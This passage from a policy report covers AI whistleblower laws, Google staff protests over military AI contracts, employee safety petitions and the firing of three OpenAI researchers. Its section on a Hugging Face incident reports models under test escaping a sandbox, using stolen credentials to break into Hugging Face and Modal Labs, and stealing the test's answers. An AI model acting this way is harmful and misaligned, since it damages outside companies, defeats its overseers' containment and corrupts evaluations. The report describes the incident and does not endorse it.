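The rules on retaliation are fairly strong for covered employees. The statute, as published on FindLaw, bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent protected reports. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden matters because employers nearly always give another reason, as OpenAI did when it dismissed a safety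 executive in January 2026. A judge deciding whether to grant temporary protection must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

The Institute considers the state's maximum fine of $10,000 for retaliation far too small to deter a large developer. A lawsuit is the greater threat, since an employee who wins can receive damages and legal fees.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any that accuse them personally. But if only a few people knew about a problem, managers may work out who reported it, as BART's managers did, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the statute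 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim if the company identified and fired them.

### Other laws and proposals

Unlike California, New York has removed whistleblower protections from its frontier AI law. The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The amended version, signed in March 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, omits that section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's general labour law already covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even to one person, so the amendment removes less protection than it appears to. In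 these respects, the labour law is broader than California's AI-specific law.

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that copies most of California's whistleblower rules, including the limit to covered employees (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to follow a published framework until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

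Congress has not yet passed a law for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades, and that courts have not required the danger to be an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

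In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The whistleblower proposal has not become law.

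A rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken some state protections. The bipartisan draft, released in June 2026, would prohibit retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents it as extending the leading state protections nationwide. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that it lacks California's requirements to tell covered staff about their rights and give them an anonymous reporting channel. The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and California's SB 53 would be among the most affected. In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on part of it.

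The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Covering relatives could matter in AI, since the Institute notes that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry. In November 2025 the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel through which insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

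### A model released against the company's own policy

Suppose a company's safety policy says it will complete a test for help with biological weapons before any release, and an employee learns that the company released a model without finishing the test. No law requires this test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* used much the same example in 2025 to show that a clearly risky action might not violate any existing law. Whether the law protects an employee who reports the release now depends on where the employee works and what the policy says.

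| Law | Status in December 2026 | Would it protect a report of the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, for any employee of a large developer, if the broken promise is in its published framework |
| New York labour law | In force | Yes, if the release creates a substantial danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whistleblower rules start in January 2027 | Not yet; until 2028, probably only for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk |
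| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Probably, if skipping the test also breaches the company's duties under the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer violates state law if it breaks a published safety commitment, so an employee who reports the violation does not have to prove that anyone was in danger. If the commitment appears only in an internal document, or the company earns less than $500 million a year, the employee must argue that there is a catastrophic risk. An engineer on the product team might know for certain that the company skipped a test it had promised to run and still have no protection for reporting it.

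The wording of the policy matters just as much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider a delay has arguably kept its promise even if it considers the delay very briefly.

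The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully. But employees can only report a breach if the framework makes specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. SB 53 allows companies to weaken commitments as long as they publish the change and their reasons. A developer therefore breaks the law if it skips a test that its framework requires, but not if it openly removes the test from the framework first. This may encourage companies to promise less.

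Even a protected report may do little to change a company's behavior. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for violating a framework. In the first section's example, the early release brings in $100 million, so the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. Publicity could cost it far more, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press. If an employee reports a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of the law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene.

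The EU's penalties are much larger. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework. Breaking the framework may be evidence of a breach of the Act, though it is not automatically one. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

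An employee in San Francisco with a Californian contract could report to the AI Office about a model their company sells in Europe, but European law would probably not help them much if the company then dismissed them.

### The case for secrecy, and ways to meet it

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A report explaining how testers got a model to help with a weapon could show others how to do the same. Training methods are also trade secrets, and a company that cannot protect them may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

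Disclosure to trusted outsiders carries risks too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data from the bank Capital One.

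None of this justifies a blanket ban on criticism. An employee can say that a company skipped a test without revealing how the test works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that companies can safely publish what their competitors already know, and that the government can receive more sensitive information if it keeps that information secure. Details of a specific vulnerability should first go to the people who can fix it.

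A regulator can therefore be a better recipient than a newspaper for a report that contains secrets. Federal trade secret law already gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover someone who reports a danger that is legal.

This approach also requires employees to trust the regulator to keep their names secret, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 requires neither anonymity nor confidentiality when someone reports to the state. The regulator also needs staff who can judge a disputed safety test. Otherwise the employee takes the risk of reporting for nothing, while the company's secrets stay protected.

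Homewood and colleagues propose that companies hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. The company could vet the reviewers, log every file they open and let them read the most sensitive documents only in a secure room. The board would get a detailed report, and staff could get a lightly redacted one under a confidentiality agreement. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, so a review can bring out concerns without anyone becoming a whistleblower. But some may still censor themselves, especially if they think management will find out who said what. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

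The EU directive keeps public disclosure as a last resort, as the Right to Warn signers wanted. It protects someone who goes public if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action, generally within three months. They can go public sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An AI employee may well need that exception, since a company can finish testing a model and release it in less than three months. To use it, they would have to judge that a model nobody outside the company has seen is already an imminent danger, without knowing whether a court would later agree.

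## Google staff and military AI, 2018 to 2026

A whistleblower usually acts alone and depends on the law for protection. Employees who protest together are partly protected by their numbers, and they don't need secret documents if the press has already reported what they object to. Google staff have protested together over military AI twice. They got the company to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but failed to stop a much broader one in 2026.

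### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning. The military had about 1,100 drones, according to The Intercept. Software that labelled buildings and other objects in their footage would help analysts choose targets for strikes against the Islamic State. Google won the work that September through another contractor, ECS Federal, and kept quiet about it.

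Many employees learned of the contract in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it. Google told them it was worth only $9 million, but later leaks showed that executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work because Google "should not be in the business of war". Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so nearly 5% signed. About a dozen people resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition, as Castelino reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018).

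On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other ways. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because of the new principles.

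Google had 85,000 employees and could easily replace the dozen who resigned, so losing their labour cannot have hurt it much. The pressure probably came from bad publicity and the prospect of more resignations. Giving way was also easy, because Google only had to let a small contract run out.

The Pentagon's project continued without Google's AI. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has since adopted a version of Maven built by the data company Palantir as a core military system, with funding for several years.

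The protest therefore changed who did the work but did not stop it. Its more lasting result was a written rule that staff could hold Google to in later disputes.

### The end of the weapons pledge

That rule lasted until February 2025, when Google published new principles without the promises about weapons and surveillance. Google would now judge a project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later told staff that the principles had not changed.

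In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the company, objects that this is not a principle. He thinks the point of a principle is to commit yourself in advance, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it when the benefits look large. The change also weakened any future protest. By 2026, employees who objected to a weapons contract could no longer say that Google was breaking its word, as they could have in 2024, only that it was making a mistake.

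Google still turned down some military work. On 11 February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Later that month the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When Anthropic refused, the administration cancelled the company's government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously given only to foreign companies.

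Just before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse the demands that Anthropic had refused. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter had just over 200 signatures on the Thursday evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, and nearly 900 by 10 March.

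### Google's classified contract

Turner tried to stop Google from signing a classified deal. He judged that management would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-lead of its Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a private petition asking Dean to act.

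He thought a larger group of senior people would be easier to break up, because Google could offer a few of them huge bonuses to stay and the rest would no longer know who was willing to leave. Dean did join more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google went on negotiating.

Turner also tried to work through management. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body that would report to staff every year, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner says they never did. This is only Turner's side, and he admits that readers cannot check all of it.

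On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Google cannot see how the military uses its AI on classified systems, so the signers thought that refusing all such work was the only way to be sure of preventing harm, according to a Washington Post report carried in News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

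A contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say nothing obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. One legal researcher said Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful.

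Management did not yield, and told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, still a far smaller share of the workforce than in 2018.

| Protest | Signatures | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven letter, April 2018 | about 4,000 | about 85,000 | nearly 5% |
| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February 2026 | 573 | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% |
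| OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February 2026 | 93 | under 10,000 | at least 0.9% |
| Google, classified work letter, 27 April 2026 | over 600 | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Google, same letter, early May 2026 | about 1,000 | nearly 200,000 | 0.5% |

The February figures come from *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* on WrittenlyHub, a minor site but the only one to give the split between the companies on that date. The workforce figures cover all of Alphabet, including many people who don't work on AI. The share of staff who signed must have been higher at DeepMind, which is much smaller than Alphabet and supplied many of the signers. Still, if the same share of Alphabet's workforce had signed as in 2018, the letter would have had more than 9,000 signatures.

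Google has kept the contract. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. Turner left, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. In October two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over Google's military work. Dean left in the summer to found a company with colleagues. He said he wanted the freedom of a startup, and Turner knows of no public evidence that Dean left because of the contract.

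Staff have since won one concession, though not on the contract. Google's employment terms barred staff for life from criticising the company, and Liguori spoke to reporters anyway. In early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

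### What OpenAI's critics got

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Its staff could see that Anthropic had been stricter, and some criticised the deal publicly. Customers also boycotted ChatGPT.

On 2 March, two days after announcing the deal, OpenAI said it had agreed extra wording with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an explicit ban on using its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that Sam Altman had approached a senior Pentagon official about the changes himself, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed them. Altman later apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic".

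Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". News reports of her resignation appeared about a week after the new wording, so her resignation probably did not cause the change. Staff and customers were angry at the same time, and there is no way to tell how much each group contributed to the change.

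The concession was limited. OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon may still use its models for "all lawful purposes". The extra wording covers surveillance but not autonomous weapons. However, OpenAI says it runs its own safety checks and supplies models only through the cloud, so they cannot run on a weapon itself. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that a promise to follow the law offers little protection, because American governments have stretched the law to cover sweeping surveillance before.

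Even so, OpenAI's critics got more than Google's did. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but that Google's did not. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

### Why did Google yield only once?

The size of the contract does not seem to explain why Google gave up Maven. The contract was worth about $9 million, but executives expected it to bring in $250 million a year. The value of the 2026 deal is not public. Reuters reports that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the main AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, so the new contract may not be worth more than Maven was expected to be.

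The market for military AI has grown. The US defence budget for 2026 set aside $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and a company that refuses one contract may lose its chance at others. But Google gave up its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, so the size of a contract did not always determine whether the company pursued it.

Rivals were ready to take the work both times, so their existence cannot explain the different outcomes. Other technology companies had wanted the Maven contract, and Google must have known that one of them would probably replace it. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already signed, so Google attracted less attention by joining them. Their signing probably weakened the second protest by reducing the bad publicity, which is part of S, the losses that staff can impose.

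Government pressure is the clearest new factor. Nobody punished Google for leaving Maven, but in 2026 its managers had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from the military and its contractors. If a contract is worth $200 million and a staff protest would cost $300 million, the company turns the contract down. If refusing also carries a 10% chance of losing $5 billion in other sales, an expected loss of $500 million, the contract is effectively worth $700 million and the company accepts it despite the protest.

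The Maven protest may have added to this pressure. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff protests. They worried that Google would do so again, and the brief that Dean signed increased their concern. A protest can therefore cost a company business years later, which is a strong deterrent. But it also gives companies that want military customers a reason to show that staff can no longer change managers' minds.

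Pressure, too, is only part of the explanation. Google's leaders were already moving toward military work, having dropped the company's weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and agreed in December 2025 to supply Gemini to the Defense Department. Neither pressure nor competition explains why Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's. The Pentagon had already accepted extra limits on surveillance from OpenAI, and Google could have asked for the same.

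Timing may explain part of that difference. When OpenAI asked for changes, the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic and needed another supplier. Eight weeks later, the Pentagon had at least two suppliers, so Google had less bargaining power. OpenAI had also announced its deal publicly, while Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating one.

Another possible reason is that employees have become easier to replace. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that industry-wide layoffs have weakened staff and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people starting their careers could replace those who leave (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

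This fits ordinary engineers better than leading researchers. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep Dean and his colleagues when they wanted to leave. Turner concludes that Dean never threatened to resign over the contract, because it contains no binding limits. That assumes a threat would have worked, which nobody knows. If Dean made a threat in private and Google ignored it, the contract would look the same.

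### Making it harder to organise

Laura Nolan also said that Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In 2018 these had let employees reach colleagues they had never met. In May 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many staff had not heard of the contract or the letter against it. Closing a forum can reduce a protest by keeping staff from learning about it, even if nobody becomes more afraid or changes their mind.

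Google also controlled what people could post in the channels that remained. Liguori wanted to discuss Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. She told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting, so she posted links to news articles in internal channels. Google deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language.

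In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. No Tech for Apartheid, which organized the sit-ins, said the total eventually reached about 50. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted work, while the group said some had only been bystanders.

A sit-in is much more confrontational than a letter, so these dismissals do not show that Google would punish someone for signing a letter. But employees may not want to find out which forms of protest Google would punish. Liguori said that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. Google told the BBC that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

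Employees could still organise despite these measures. Turner posted about the Pentagon's demands in DeepMind's discussion channel, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he noted their names and wrote to them privately about his petition. This method works in a unit whose members share a channel and a background in AI, but it is a slow way to reach the rest of a company of nearly 200,000 people.

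The other possibility is that fewer people at Google now object to military work. Alphabet has more than doubled in size since 2018, and many newcomers joined when its military contracts were already public. Another DeepMind employee told the BBC that some of the strongest objectors have left, which would make the remaining staff, on average, more willing to accept such work. Others may have come to agree with Google's leaders. The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) quotes Walker telling staff that working with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

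The number of signatures cannot show which of these explanations is right, because a fall from nearly 5% to 0.5% could mean that staff were afraid, had not heard about the letter, thought it was pointless or supported the contract. Nobody seems to have asked Google's employees the same questions in 2018 and 2026. An anonymous survey could separate fear from agreement by comparing the share who object in private with the share who sign. It could also measure how many people had already heard of the contract. The evidence so far supports a firm judgement only on the outside factors. Rivals and the expected size of the contract cannot explain the reversal alone, and government pressure probably explains some of it.

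Staff were also protesting against different things in 2018 and 2026. Maven was a single project with an obvious military use, and employees could argue about what it did, whereas the 2026 contract covers any lawful use, most of which Google will never see. Google's ethics review could reject a contest to build drone swarms because the purpose was clear from the title. Under the new contract, the military may use Gemini to help choose a target without needing approval from anyone at Google, so staff may never again discover a specific project like Maven.

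### Should employees decide defence policy?

Many people think Google was right to refuse its staff. Voters elect a government to run the country's defence, which answers to Congress and the courts for how it uses force. Nobody elected the 1,000 people who signed the letter, some of whom are not American and live outside the United States. Staff with the power to deny the military a dangerous system could also deny it one the country needed. Altman made a similar argument during the dispute with Anthropic, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

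The usual reply is that refusing to build something does not stop the government from getting it. After Google's staff rejected Maven, the Pentagon hired other companies and the project grew. The employees had decided only what they and their company would do, as a construction firm does when it declines to build a prison. Suppliers also routinely negotiate conditions with governments.

Elections have not settled many of the disputed questions either. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the government can legally buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Congress passed most of the relevant laws before such analysis was possible. Voters also know little about what happens on classified networks, so they can hardly object to it. Turner adds that even someone who thinks the United States must stay ahead of authoritarian countries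 can support some military uses and refuse others. Turner also says that Google could have lobbied Congress for legal limits after it signed.

The reply is less convincing when every supplier refuses at once. If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all joined Anthropic, the Pentagon could not have bought a leading American model on its own terms, and AI companies and their staff would have come close to setting the policy themselves. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an attempt to unite two of those companies. The signers could answer that Congress could still have passed a law requiring companies to supply the military. That would have meant a public debate and a vote, whereas the Pentagon tried to get what it wanted by threatening a supplier. A federal judge later described the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

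## Public warnings by AI company staff about safety

Google's staff objected to what a customer might do with the company's AI. Other AI employees worry that the technology itself is dangerous and that their employers are building it too fast. A company can't satisfy them by dropping a contract, because they object to its main business.

### The departures of 2024

OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Lawfare, he also said his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as the two left.

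Over the next few months, at least eight more researchers who had worked on the safety of future AI left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI lost expertise but kept releasing models. Leike and at least three of the eight, including Schulman, went to work for its rival Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems and steal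 the answers to the test. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. During that time, OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what their models had done. This is a new difficulty for the enforcement described so far, which relies on insiders noticing what their company does. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, so employees had no such decision to oppose or report. An employee could have objected beforehand to how OpenAI isolated its tests, but only if they had realised that the sandbox was inadequate.

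The incident made it easier to raise the alarm because employees who previously had only forecasts could now point to an actual event. One Meta engineer called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign".

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request was that the US government support international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Yet no company or country, they wrote, wants to slow down alone.

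The petition did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this was why so many people signed. Someone could support preparing for a slowdown without believing it was time for one.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Some of them later left their companies, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic.

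On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask estimated the share of staff who had signed at each company, using employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough, and Google's is probably too high because the staff estimate seems to cover little more than DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google. The 199 signers are about 0.1% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees. More people signed later, and OpenAI's total eventually reached 394.

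About 1,000 Google employees had signed the letter against classified military work that spring, roughly five times as many as signed the new petition, even though the letter demanded much more. The petition may have drawn fewer of them because it had less to do with Google in particular. It may also have spread mainly through networks of safety researchers, who are more common at Anthropic.

### Can a petition constrain an employer that endorses it?

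OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, and Anthropic had called in early June for a coordinated way to pause AI development. Staff at the two companies were therefore asking for something their leaders already said they wanted.

The petition adds almost nothing to S, the losses that staff can impose on a company. None of the signers threatened to resign or stop work, and no company promised not to speed up. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of how many people would act against their employer's wishes, since signing a petition that the employer has endorsed carries little risk. Still, almost a quarter of the first signers stayed anonymous, so some may have thought signing could hurt them.

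Critics made similar points. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote "It is their company. They could just stop" in a comment quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Others suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors, though nobody has shown that this was the motive. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as the one at OpenAI did in 2023, but that this letter was aimed at a government that would probably ignore it.

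Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, was glad that the petition existed but thought its signers had understated the danger. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse.

OpenAI's other commitments give some support to the sceptics. Within about ten days, it endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can hold both views, but a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. Since OpenAI was willing to support both letters, it probably does not feel tightly bound by either.

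The signers' main answer to Sinofsky is that one company can't solve the problem by stopping alone. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. In terms of the inequality, the petition is an attempt to reduce G, the gain from breaking a safety rule. Suppose skipping three months of testing is worth $100 million to a company, and $90 million of that comes from customers who would otherwise go to a faster rival. If a government makes the rival wait too, G falls to $10 million. A threatened walkout that would cost the company $20 million is then enough to make it do the tests, though it wouldn't have been before.

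This is a good reason to petition a government, but a petition works only if the government acts. The Trump administration had long argued that international rules would hold the United States back against China. By early October, American technology leaders had signed a voluntary safety pledge with the president, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A voluntary pledge does not stop a rival from going faster, and there is no evidence that the petition led to this one.

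Some signers also wanted to show their colleagues and competitors how many people shared their concern. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Abdalla and colleagues found that computer science students underestimated how much their peers cared about ethics, and a public statement could help correct this kind of misjudgment. An employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues are worried has more reason to raise the subject at work.

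Seventy of the first signers added public comments, and some went well beyond the petition. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, thought competition was making AI companies minimise their work on catastrophic risks. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think that AI was yet advancing dangerously fast, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. The 1,324 signers would not necessarily all support a slowdown.

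Signing the petition meant more at Meta because the signers were publicly disagreeing with the head of their company. On the day that Meta's chief scientist and about 60 colleagues signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The petition did not, however, call for any changes at Meta.

The endorsements may become more useful if OpenAI or Anthropic lobbies against a law that would create these tools, because staff could point out that the company's own leaders had asked for them. That would embarrass the company, though Google survived similar embarrassment when it dropped its weapons pledge.

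### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and damaged the trust its work depends on. The company did not say what the information was or who had received it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

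About a week later, the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three quite different situations.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them. He wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.

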